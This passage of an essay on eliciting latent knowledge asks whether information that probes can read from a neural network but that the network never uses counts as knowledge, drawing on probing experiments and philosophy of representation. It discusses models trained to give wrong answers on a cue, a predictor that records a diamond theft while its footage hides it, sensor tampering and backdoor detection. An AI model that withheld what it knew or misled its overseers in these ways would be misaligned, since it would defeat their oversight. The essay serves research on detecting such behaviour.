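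Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on tasks where two features each predicted the right answer perfectly. A probe could read colour more easily than shape, and shape more easily than texture, as in untrained networks. Training sometimes made the less readable feature even harder to read, although that feature alone would have been enough to do the task. So a network may represent a fact poorly even when the fact is relevant to its task. These experiments measured only what a probe could read, not whether the networks' answers depended on the less readable feature.

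### Combinations with no obvious use

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks 2024) reports that linear probes can read the XOR of two features from a language model's activations. The XOR is true when exactly one of the features is true. A linear probe adds up weighted activations and compares the total with a threshold, which cannot compute an XOR from two features that the network represents separately. The four combinations of true and false lie at the corners of a square, the XOR is true at two opposite corners, and no straight line separates those two from the others. If a linear probe can read the XOR, the network must have done some further computation, so leftover input cannot explain the result.

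Marks had been arguing with Rohin Shah, who suggested that language models often represent such combinations even without an obvious reason to. Marks thought this implausible and set out to refute it, using statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", half of them beginning with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". In the language model LLaMA-2-13B, linear probes on layer 14 could detect whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". They could also detect the XOR of the two, meaning that exactly one was true, almost perfectly. A probe that detected whether at least one was true would match the XOR on three of the four combinations, or 75% of the time.

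The XOR seems to be a product of training. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed what the model had learned but kept the weights' overall statistics, probes could still detect the two words, but their accuracy on the XOR was no higher than 75%.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether the XOR has a use. One suggested that a model computes many combinations because the ones it will need are not yet determined early in its computation, and that later layers use only a few. An XOR with "not" might well be useful, because negation reverses whether a statement is true. But Marks also found the XOR of whether a text contained "true" or "false" and whether it ended in "banana" or "shed", and that XOR has no obvious use.

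Other replies treated the XOR as a by-product. If the same attention heads bring in both features, the model may represent one feature slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe could detect the difference. A later reply used a toy model to argue that a circuit that computes any one combination of the features, such as "both", also makes the XOR readable. Marks favoured the explanation that the model computes many useful features that each correlate weakly with some combination of the two, and the probe adds up these weak signals. On any of these accounts, the model could be using the computation that produces the XOR without using the XOR itself.

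The XOR was also less prominent than the two features it combines. "Alice" and "not" appeared among the three directions along which the activations varied most, while the XOR appeared only from about the sixth direction onwards. This is consistent with the XOR being a by-product, but also with the model using it only a little.

The result may not generalize. One commenter, using a different model, could read a name and the sentiment of a product review each with over 90% accuracy, but could read their XOR with at most 75%. Another found that XOR accuracy in Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. Marks's city data also had a flaw. It contained only 1,500 statements and 1,500 negations, compared with 5,120 numbers in each activation, and Marks accepted that the training and test statements were not fully independent.

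There is also a mathematical limit on how far the result could extend. Each new feature doubles the number of subsets whose XOR a model could represent. A reply to the post proved that making all the XORs of n features linearly readable takes about 2^(n/2) activation dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough for at most 24 features. Models represent far more features than that, so they can contain only a small fraction of the possible XORs, perhaps mostly those of two or three features.

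Marks tested what probes could read but did not intervene to see whether the model's output depended on it. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" is therefore a plausible but unproven example of idle information in a trained language model.

### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, made both measurements on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. For each of six grammatical properties of words, they trained a linear probe to identify the property from BERT's final representation of the word, and recorded the probe's accuracy. They then deleted the directions that the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered representation to BERT's word-prediction layer to see how often it still predicted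 the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of directions at random.

BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label | Word accuracy after deleting the property | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (subject, object and so on) | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
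| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Whether a phrase ends here | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe detected phrase boundaries quite well, but deleting that information slightly improved the model's predictions. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, but deleting them did the most damage. Across all six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from deletion, although six is a small sample for a correlation.

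The random deletions help show how much of the damage came from losing each property. Eliminating grammatical relations required removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage, so this result is little evidence that BERT was using grammatical relations. The evidence that it used the 45 parts of speech is much stronger, because accuracy fell to 12.3% when they were deleted and to 56.5% after the random deletion. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels to the altered representation and retrained the last step. This fully or almost fully restored accuracy for every property except grammatical relations, so the missing labels could account for most of the damage.

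Phrase boundaries are the best example of idle information here, but they are idle only for a particular task. In the main test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy was so high. During training, BERT usually has to predict hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, accuracy was 57.7% before any deletions. Deleting information about where phrases start reduced it to 56.9%, and deleting information about where they end reduced it to 56.2%. Random deletions reduced it only to 57.5% and 57.3%. This small effect suggests that BERT uses phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess a hidden word. Someone who explained only its predictions of visible words would miss this.

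Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. A network could compute where a phrase begins, use this to determine which words belong together, and still carry the boundary in its last layer when it is no longer useful. Deleting the boundary from that layer would not change the prediction, although a full explanation of the prediction would have to include it. The procedure also removes only information that a linear probe can find.

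Researchers can also test how much of a whole activation the output needs, instead of deleting one property at a time. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) does this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers usually train it to reproduce the original activation closely, but Braun and colleagues put the rewritten activation back into the language model and trained the autoencoder to keep the model's output probabilities the same. They call a feature functionally important if it is important for explaining the network's behaviour on its training distribution. This is close to the explanation-based definition of knowledge, with all of the model's ordinary outputs as the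 behaviour to be explained.

In layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, a standard dictionary used an average of 69.4 entries per token and raised the model's loss by 0.145 from a baseline of 3.139. The dictionary trained on outputs used 27.5 entries and raised the loss by almost the same amount, 0.144. The pattern was similar in layer 2 (73.5 entries for the standard dictionary against 33.4) and layer 10 (162.7 against 62.3).

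A dictionary trained on outputs can preserve them by a route that the model does not normally use, as a misleading patch can, so these results alone do not show that well over half of what GPT-2 represents is idle. The activations in later layers did become quite different from the original ones, and dictionaries trained from different random starting points had very different entries. Braun and colleagues therefore trained another version that also had to reproduce the activations of the later layers. It needed 36.8 entries in layer 6, about half as many as the standard dictionary, and its effect on the loss was slightly smaller.

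Even this figure does not measure the share of idle information, because dictionary entries do not each hold a fixed amount of information. Standard dictionaries tend to split one feature into several similar ones, and two entries that the model treats alike might be one feature in a better description. The experiment does show that reproducing an activation is a different goal from reproducing its effects. Braun and colleagues found a direction that mattered little to the output, which the standard dictionary preserved accurately and the version that had to match later layers dropped.

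### Answers that a model recognises but does not give

People do not usually count information about phrase boundaries or XORs as knowledge. A fact such as which company made a bus is closer to the stolen diamond example, because a person could ask the model about it and get a wrong answer.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether language models have more factual knowledge than they express. They asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B roughly 1,700 questions about the spouses of people, the authors of books, the manufacturers of products and the labels that released recordings. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to judge which were right, and added the right answer if it was missing.

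They measure a model's knowledge of a fact, K, by scoring right and wrong answers to a question. K is the share of all right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. It measures external knowledge when the scores come from the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge when they come from its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than any external one.

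The internal score came from a linear probe, trained on separate questions to identify right answers from the model's activations after it had processed a question and a candidate answer. The three external scores were the probability that the model would produce the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that it would output "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

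One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. When asked whether each answer was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of all four wrong answers, so K was 1 by the internal score. K was 5/8 by the best external score.

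The internal score gave a higher K than any external score for every model and question type. The average advantage over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also ruled out other wordings of the right answer and required its probability to be below 0.01.

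This information can also improve the model's answers. Choosing the sample that the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the samples had always included the right answer, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

It isn't clear that this hidden knowledge is idle, however. The probe reads activations that the model produces after someone has put "Volvo Buses" in its input. Those activations don't exist when the model is about to write "BMW" as its own answer. The experiment therefore shows that the model recognises an answer it can't produce, much as a person may recognise a name they couldn't recall, a comparison that Gekhman and colleagues also make. It doesn't show that the right answer is present and unused when the model gives the wrong one.

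Some of the information also affects the model's judgments of whether answers are correct. For all three models, asking whether an answer was correct revealed more than either measure of how likely the model was to produce it. A model's ability to recognise "Volvo Buses" may play no part in explaining the answers it produces, but it is at least partly in use if the behaviour to be explained includes judging other people's answers.

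That leaves the gap between the probe and the model's best judgment of its own answers. The extra information the probe finds might be idle, or it might affect outputs that Gekhman and colleagues did not measure, such as what the model writes after an answer or how it responds to a differently worded question. They used only one wording of each question and did not remove the information to see what would change. They also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, because the method requires many samples, and their results may not carry over to the much larger models of 2026.

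### Wrong answers on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied models that give wrong answers when they could give right ones. They trained each model to answer true-or-false questions correctly if the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a particular systematic mistake if it mentioned "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. For 23 + 41, Bob would accept 74 and reject the true sum, 64. Training eight base models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks produced 96 quirky models.

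The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the right answers from activations on Alice prompts, and tested them on Bob prompts. There, a probe would give Bob's wrong answers if it had learned to predict the model's output, and Alice's right answers if it had learned to predict the truth. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, measured on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). They still recovered 75% when trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

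Probes on middle layers usually matched the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. The later layers still contained information about the truth. With correct labels for Bob prompts, a probe on the final layer scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice prompts.

Mallen and colleagues also used activations to detect when the model was behaving abnormally. They combined the outputs of probes from all layers, measured which combinations were typical on easy Alice questions, and flagged unusual ones. The best versions distinguished hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with a score of 0.95, without any examples of Bob during training. This is a simple form of the anomaly detection that Christiano proposed, but it uses statistics of the activations and does not explain them.

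Whether the truth is idle on a Bob prompt depends partly on Bob's mistake. In the addition task, the obvious way to find Bob's answer is to work out the true sum and increase its first digit. If the model does this, the true sum helps to explain the wrong answer, even if the fact that the probe reads (whether the stated sum is correct) does not. Another task asks whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, and Bob answers according to whether it lies east or west of the prime meridian, so the model doesn't need the latitude to predict his answer. In the inference task, Bob looks only for negative words such as "not" and "never", so it doesn't matter whether one sentence contradicts the other.

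The same method recovered 92% of the gap on addition, 91% on hemispheres and 98% on inference. If the truth were decodable only because the model needed it to construct Bob's mistakes, probes should have done worse on the last two tasks. The order of the prompt also matters. In the addition task the name comes after the sum, so the model has to process the sum before it can tell whose answer to give. In the inference task the name comes first, so the model could in principle ignore the true answer from the start. The truth is still easy to decode there, which makes that task the best candidate in these experiments for idle information about a fact.

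One possible reason is that the training was too light to remove the true answer. Mallen and colleagues ran most of their experiments with LoRA, which makes a small adjustment to a pretrained model's weights. LoRA may have left the model's computation of the true answer in place and changed only what happened afterwards. But heavier training did not remove the truth either. When they adjusted all the weights, the best probes still recovered 69% of the gap between easy Alice questions and hard Bob ones, compared with 76% with LoRA on the same set of models.

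The truth might also contribute to Bob's answer less directly. Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered the "chameleon hypothesis", in which a model always represents the truth and then modifies its output to suit the context. If so, the truth is an intermediate step even when the final answer is wrong, and an explanation of the answer has to include it. Alternatively, the model could represent both Alice's and Bob's answers and choose between them based on the name. Probes that had learned Bob's answers on Bob prompts also tended to give them on Alice prompts, which fits this second possibility better. In that case, the model represents both answers whichever one it gives, and anyone who counts all decodable information as knowledge would have to explain why Bob's mistakes don't count too.

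Mallen and colleagues tested whether the directions that their probes used affected Bob's answers. They took the model's activations on Bob prompts and reflected them across the probe's boundary, which turns a "true" reading into a "false" one of the same strength. Then they measured how well the model's output still matched Bob's labels. Directions that join the average activation for true statements to the average for false ones had a much larger effect than directions from logistic regression, a standard way of training a probe. Yet logistic regression read the truth on Bob prompts at least as well, recovering 81% of the gap compared with 76% for the difference between averages. Here, too, a direction's accuracy in reading a fact is a poor guide to how much the output depends on that direction.

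The effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where the truth was easiest to read in both contexts. We would expect this if the truth were mostly idle on Bob prompts. But a reflection can push activations outside their normal range, and the researchers suspected that this explained some of the differences between layers. A more convincing test would take a Bob prompt from the inference task, copy in activations from a prompt with the same negative words but the opposite true answer, and see whether Bob's answer changed.

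Newer methods can extract more detail from activations than a true-or-false probe. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky models as evidence that models that give wrong answers can still contain the correct ones. It trains a second persona within the model to report what the first leaves out, and contrasts this with LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train separate decoders to interpret activations. Such methods could reveal facts that a linear probe misses, but a successful report would not show whether the model's original answer depended on the fact.

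The quirky models, at least, use their representation of the truth for some prompts. The same weights answer Alice's prompts correctly, and explaining those answers requires that representation. It could be idle only relative to a narrower target behaviour, such as the answers to Bob in the inference task.

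## Should information that a model never uses count as knowledge?

Two people could agree on everything that probes and interventions show about the vault's predictor and still disagree about whether it knows that the diamond is gone. They would be disagreeing about whether the predictor must use a record of that fact for the record to count as knowledge. Some philosophers think it must, some think it need not, and some think it is enough that the system could use the record.

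Two versions of the theft note help separate these views. In both, the camera plays a loop every night, so the predicted images are the same whether or not the note records a theft. The *sealed* note has no path to any output, and only an outsider with a probe can recover it. The *readable* note belongs to a predictor with a second output that answers questions in words. Nobody has asked where the diamond is, but if someone did, this output would use the note to answer correctly.

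### The case for requiring use

Knowing that the diamond is gone seems to involve representing it as gone, so one could deny that the predictor knows this by denying that the note represents anything.

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that a state counts as a representation only if it functions as one in a system. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, quotes his demand that a representation's content be "in some way pertinent to how it is used". Ramsey mainly objected to treating receptors as representations. Receptors are states that something in the environment reliably switches on. The immune system reliably reacts to infections, but we would not say that its function is to represent them. If every such reaction counted, representations would be everywhere, and the claim that minds work by using them would be trivial.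 Grush (2008), in a review of the book, adds that for Ramsey, calling a receptor a representation explains no more than calling it a link in a causal chain.

The sealed note is a receptor with no effects. The readable note changes the predictor's answers, but perhaps that isn't enough for Ramsey. Fred Dretske had proposed that a receptor becomes a representation when a system uses it to produce behaviour, and Ramsey rejected this too. He accepted internal models that a system reasons with, such as a simulation of the vault in which one element stands for the diamond. A note that merely switches an answer from "safe" to "stolen" would be a relay. By this strict standard, a predictor could rely on its note every night without representing thefts. Several philosophers, whom Ward lists, think Ramsey dismissed receptors too quickly, but one can agree with them and still think that some use is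 necessary.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this weaker requirement into something that researchers can test. Take the activations that a network produces over the inputs of some task, and a property of those inputs, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Harding proposes that the activations represent the property if they meet three criteria:

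- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: on a particular input, the activations could at least in principle get the property wrong.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. A probe that works on new inputs establishes the first. If Z is the property and h the activation, the information that h carries about Z is H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing h. A probe's expected loss is never lower than the remaining uncertainty, so h carries at least H(Z) minus that loss. A perfect probe on the theft note has zero loss, so the activation carries the full 0.469 bits of information about the property.

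To test whether a network uses information, a researcher has to remove it from the activation, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and see whether the network performs worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information, so Harding requires the intervention to reduce the certainty of every successful probe that could plausibly resemble what those layers do. In her terms, a successful probe shows that information is exploitable, while the intervention tests whether the network exploits it. The predictor exploits neither theft note when it produces its images, although both are exploitable.

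The misrepresentation criterion may provide the best argument for requiring use. For Harding, an activation is wrong about a property if it leads the later layers to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks. If the sealed note fails to switch on when a robber takes the diamond, nothing later in the predictor goes wrong as a result. An owner who read the note through a probe would be misled, but the predictor would not have made a mistake. It is hard to see how the note could be the predictor's belief about the diamond if the predictor can't be wrong because of it. A chart that nobody uses can still be wrong about where a bay is, because people agree on how to read charts. This might seem to show that an unused note can be wrong too, but the only agreed way of reading the note is the one that comes with the probe.

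Harding's criteria are relative to a task, much as the explanation-based definition is relative to a target behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this relativity makes claims about representation much less general and therefore less useful in explanations. In the toy predictor, for example, the note stops representing thefts once the camera starts looping every night, although nothing inside the predictor has changed. Similarly, the readable note represents thefts relative to answering questions but not relative to predicting images, so Harding's criteria give no task-independent answer to whether it represents them.

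*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four standards for a belief-like representation in a language model, without tying belief to one task. The representation should be accurate on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs, coherent when statements are reworded or combined, and uniform across different subjects. The model should also tend to use it, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine its output. Herrmann and Levinstein include this last standard because both everyday psychology and decision theory treat beliefs as guides to action. They also want beliefs to help explain why a model performs well, and a representation that made no difference to performance could not do that.

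In one example, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. A researcher finds the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shifts it towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the model was using the representation as a belief. Such tests are harder to design for beliefs than for grammar, because a researcher can't predict what a belief will lead a model to do without knowing something about the model's aims. More true beliefs would help an honest model inform people, but they would also help a deceptive model mislead them.

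Herrmann and Levinstein also have a practical reason for not relying on accuracy alone. In earlier work, they tested probes that had appeared to find a model's beliefs. Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements. The probes had found something that matched the truth only on the original kind of statement. Other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, would match the truth on almost any set of statements that people can label with confidence. Evidence that the model uses the information can help rule these out. This reason doesn't apply to the theft note, which equals T because we built the predictor that way, but it would apply to anything that looked like a theft note in a real network.

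Their standards are matters of degree, chosen partly to be useful to people interpreting models. The sealed note is accurate, but the predictor has no tendency to use it, so it is a poor candidate for a belief. The readable note is a better one. A use condition that refers to tendencies doesn't require actual use. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and the predictor can likewise have a tendency to use the readable note to answer questions nobody has asked yet.

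### Records that nobody reads

People know many things they will never act on, which seems to count against requiring that knowledge be used. Flint (2021) ran into this problem in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* while looking for a physical definition of the accumulation of knowledge. Flint tries out the idea that knowledge is whatever produces effective action, and proposes a way to measure it.

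One way to test what a go-kart has learned about a track is to change the track at the last moment. If the kart's computer has detected a right turn ahead and planned for it, and someone swaps in a left turn, the kart will handle it worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along, because it has already begun to commit to the right turn. The drop in performance measures how much the kart had learned about the track. A simpler kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, then corrects its course. The swap makes no difference to this kart, so by this measure it had learned nothing. That is true even if it saves readings from many sensors to a hard drive, which then holds more information about the track than the planning kart does. The sealed note is like the hard drive, so it doesn't count as knowledge on this test either.

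Flint accepted the result for the hard drive but not for a ship that charts a coastline accurately and then sinks before anyone uses the chart. No action ever depends on the chart, so by this test there is no knowledge on board. Flint thought it would be strange to deny that the chart was knowledge just because nobody used it, and concluded that the definition was incomplete.

A commenter on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* replied that either both cases should count as knowledge or neither should, since someone could also retrieve the hard drive and find accurate readings on it. The commenter thought the real difference was how much computation someone would need before using the record. A chart shows the shape of the coast directly, but someone has to work out the shape of the track from the sensor readings. By this measure, the theft note is more like the chart, because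 it takes only one step to read.

However, the chart may seem to be knowledge for other reasons. If people drew it, they had surveyed the coast and could have steered by what they had seen, so somebody on the ship knew the coastline whether or not the chart itself counts as knowledge. The intuition seems weaker if a machine drew the chart on a ship with no crew. Another commenter suggested that we call a chart knowledge because we expect the people around it to be able to read it. Nobody can read the sealed note until someone builds a probe.

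In *Representation and unexploited content*, Cummins and colleagues (2006) define unexploited content as content that a representation has but that the system containing it cannot currently use. They argue that any theory of content suitable for cognitive science must allow for such content, and that teleosemantics does not. Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state's content depends on its function, roughly what evolution or learning shaped it to do.

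They argue that a system can learn to use the content of a representation only if the content is already there. For example, a hiker who has only ever used a map to follow paths may learn to read its contour lines, which showed the hills all along. Similarly, if the vault's owner trained the predictor to predict the reading of a pressure plate under the diamond, it might learn quickly because it already had a note that recorded thefts. The note would then help to explain how the predictor learned, even though it had explained none of the earlier images.

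This is a good argument that something about the theft was present before the predictor used it. But a supporter of the use condition could reply that it was information, and became knowledge when the predictor learned to use it. Cummins and colleagues also defend unexploited content, not unexploited knowledge. They suspect that philosophers have overlooked such content partly by failing to distinguish representation from indication. A map represents terrain by sharing its structure, while a warning light only indicates that something has happened. A note that is either on or off is more like a warning light, so their argument would apply better to a predictor that had a detailed internal model of the room, including an empty pedestal, but never used it to predict the footage.

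If carrying information were enough for knowledge, an image network with random weights would have known colours before it had learned anything, because Hermann and Lampinen's probe could read colour perfectly from such a network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a long tradition that treats representation as a matter of carrying information, as smoke does about fire and a thermometer does about temperature. It points out that this account poses no special barrier to language models representing the world. The difficulty is that the account poses no barrier for many other things either.

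A definition based on tracking the truth is more demanding, but it has a similar problem. On Robert Nozick's account, a person knows P if P is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. *ELK Thought Dump* adapts this account to eliciting latent knowledge by replacing the last two conditions with conditional probabilities, because the counterfactual version gives the wrong result in a case involving dominoes. A predictor that sees the first domino fall knows that the last one will fall too. If someone intervened to hold up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so the counterfactual version would wrongly imply that it did not know. Conditional probabilities avoid this because the last domino nearly always falls when the first one does.

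The post then combines the two conditions into a correlation between a fact and the reporter's answers about it. The sealed note would correlate perfectly with theft, since it is on whenever there is a theft and never otherwise. The owner needs a high correlation to trust a reporter that reads the note. But a burglar alarm can also correlate perfectly with burglaries, and we do not usually think that it knows about them. Nozick's other condition, that the knower believes P, excludes the alarm, and the dispute is over whether the predictor meets it.

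### Knowledge as something a system can do

The philosopher John Hyman's account lets unused information count as knowledge without counting every record. In "How Knowledge Works" (1999), he argues that knowledge is an ability, and that to know a fact is to be able to act, believe or doubt, among other things, with that fact as one's reason. People keep their abilities when they aren't using them. A swimmer sitting on a train still has the ability to swim, and a guard who saw the robber leave still knows that the diamond is gone, even if nobody ever asks.

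On this view, the predictor with the sealed note does not know about the theft, because the note doesn't enable it to do anything. The predictor with the readable note does know, or at least has the part of knowledge that consists of being able to answer correctly. A comment on Flint's post describes a model from economics that makes the difference precise. In the model, an agent chooses an action for every possible state of the world, and a lack of information constrains its choices. If the agent can't distinguish two states, it must take the same action in both. With the feed always looped, a predictor with a sealed note is under the same constraint as a predictor with no note. The readable note removes the constraint, because the second output can give different answers in the two states.

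It is hard to decide what "can" includes. An engineer might be able to make the predictor answer correctly by changing a few weights to connect the sealed note to the second output, but that would not show that the predictor could answer correctly all along. Someone who could learn French in a year does not know French now. A predictor that needs new weights is in a similar position, but one that only needs to be asked a question already has the ability.

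Another commenter tried to define accessible knowledge by saying that a chart contains knowledge accessible to a navigator if we could get the navigator to use it without changing either very much, for example by moving the chart onto the ship. One problem, which the commenter noticed, is that a navigator on the other side of the world would have no reason to use the chart unless we changed their goals. The definition is also hard to apply to neural networks, because additional training can change the weights by any amount, and it is unclear how much would be too much.

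Stephen Stich's "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978) distinguishes beliefs from what Stich called subdoxastic states. Beliefs combine freely with other beliefs to produce new ones, and people can normally become aware of them. Stich argued that the mind also contains subdoxastic states, which carry information and affect what we do but are largely cut off from general inference.

One of his examples is a grammatical rule that a person's language-processing system stores but that the person has never thought about. Suppose the person also believes that if this rule is correct, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Someone who believed the rule would probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the stored rule will not lead the person to that conclusion.

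The example is awkward for the explanation-based definition because the rule is in constant use. The rule helps explain the sentences the person produces, so the definition counts the person as knowing the rule relative to those sentences. Stich's distinction suggests that use might not be enough for knowledge, whether or not it is necessary.

The sealed note fails Stich's test completely. The readable note also fails if it can only trigger a fixed answer about the diamond. It would come closer to being a belief if the predictor could combine it with other information to infer that the pressure plate will show no weight or that the owner should call the insurer. The predictor doesn't have to actually use the note, because a belief can be available for inferences that nobody ever makes.

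Researchers can test for this kind of connection in language models. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. They compare five definitions of knowledge from philosophy. The strictest definition of true belief requires a model to believe everything that follows from a fact and nothing that contradicts it. A more practical definition, from J. L. Austin, requires the belief to help the model make correct and relevant predictions. The predictor draws no conclusions from the sealed note, so the note fails both definitions, although only Austin's mentions anything like use.

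The ability view seems to handle the examples best. It explains how the guard can know something without acting on it, and why the untrained network and the burglar alarm do not seem to know anything. It can also explain why the chart is a difficult case, since whether anyone can use it depends on who is nearby. Its weakness is that it needs a limit on what counts as "could use", and Stich's example suggests that the ability may have to be fairly general.

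### Can an idle note refute Christiano's approach?

These views affect the objection that nothing could falsify Christiano's approach. The commenter who raised it said that a counterexample would have to meet three conditions: the predictor correctly predicts footage in which the diamond looks safe, it knows that the diamond is not safe, and the usual explanation for safe-looking footage, the one that accounts for the training data, still applies. The commenter argued that the last two conditions conflict. If knowing about the theft requires the theft to appear in the explanation of the footage, then the usual explanation fails whenever the predictor knows about the theft.

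An idle note is the kind of case the commenter asked for, but the vault with the permanently looped camera is not quite the right example. Christiano's approach starts from training data in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. When the camera is looped, the diamond appears because of the loop, even on nights when the diamond is safe.

A different predictor avoids this problem. Suppose it predicts each frame by copying the previous one, which works on ordinary nights because the diamond does not move. The predictor also receives sound from the vault, and one of its units switches on when glass breaks, which happens only in a theft. This unit is not connected to the predicted picture. Training never creates the connection because no theft in the training data changed the footage, so the connection would not have reduced the loss.

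A robber breaks the glass and swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames. The predictor copies the previous frame, as it always does, and its prediction is correct. Its internal unit records the theft. Copying explains this prediction just as it explains the ordinary ones, so a method that looks for unusual reasons behind the picture would find none.

All three of the commenter's conditions hold if the unit's record counts as knowledge. The approach therefore has a counterexample if carrying information is enough for knowledge, but not if knowledge requires use. The second conclusion doesn't depend on the Alignment Research Center's own definition. Harding, for example, requires use for reasons unrelated to diamonds or anomaly detection. The approach is falsifiable as long as we have some independent standard for knowledge. It becomes unfalsifiable only if we judge it by its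 own explanation-based definition.

The ability view is a bigger problem for the approach if the note is readable. Suppose the copying predictor has a second output that would report the theft if someone asked. On Hyman's view, it knows about the theft, but the explanation of its picture is still the usual one. A defender of the approach would have to argue that the explanation should cover the predictor's possible answers as well as its picture, which changes the target behaviour.

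Christiano disagreed that his approach was unfalsifiable, pointing out that much of it could fail. For instance, there might be no adequate notion of explanation, or no efficient way to find explanations for important behaviours. The disputed part is roughly the claim that if every small explanation of the model's behaviour in training also applies to a new input, the model doesn't know that anything strange is happening on that input.

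He suggested that people could test this claim by looking for cases where they would intuitively say that a model knows the difference between two mechanisms, but where no explanation distinguishes them. This test does not require a formal definition of "know", because judgements about clear cases can count as evidence against a theory, just as the guard's knowledge counts against a theory that says knowledge requires action. The copying predictor is a candidate for such a case, but it isn't decisive because people will probably disagree about it, as they did about the chart and the hard drive. It also falls outside the cases that the 2021 criteria were meant to capture, since the note does not lower the loss.

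Christiano also suggested dropping the word "know", which he described as an intuitive waypoint that one can skip if it is too ambiguous. He ultimately cared about whether training could produce a model that carries out an elaborate plan to interfere with the sensors, even though no explanation separates this from the normal case. He also proposed checking the method on real examples such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains a model to show when it receives a special input. A researcher who plants a backdoor knows when it is active, and so doesn't need to decide what the model knows to check whether the method detects it.

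This is a reasonable way to keep a research programme testable, but it does not resolve the disagreement about the note. The new question is about what produces a plan, and only a record that was used to produce the plan would be relevant to it. Dropping the word therefore has much the same effect as adopting a use condition, but without an argument that knowledge requires use.

### Holding information and being guided by it

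The word "know" may refer either to holding decodable information about a fact or to being guided by that information. The commenter who compared the chart with the hard drive made a similar distinction, between how much knowledge something contains, regardless of who has access to it, and how easily a particular agent can extract it.

When we talk about people, we rarely need to separate having information from using it. A guard who remembers the theft can usually mention it, worry about it and consider it when deciding whether to lock the door. Stich's grammatical rule is an exception, and people hesitate to say that anyone "knows" it. In neural networks, the two properties separate more easily. Fierro and colleagues surveyed about 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two professions preferred different definitions of knowledge, so the surveyed experts share no single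 definition that would decide such cases.

If "know" can mean either holding information or being guided by it, someone who says that the predictor knows about the theft and someone who denies it could both be right. Both predictors hold the information, but the one with the sealed note never uses it, while the one with the readable note would use it if someone asked the right question. The explanation-based definition would then describe which information guides a chosen behaviour, and the vault's owner would need a probe or some other readout to find out what else the predictor holds.

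## Does explaining more of the model's behaviour solve the problem?

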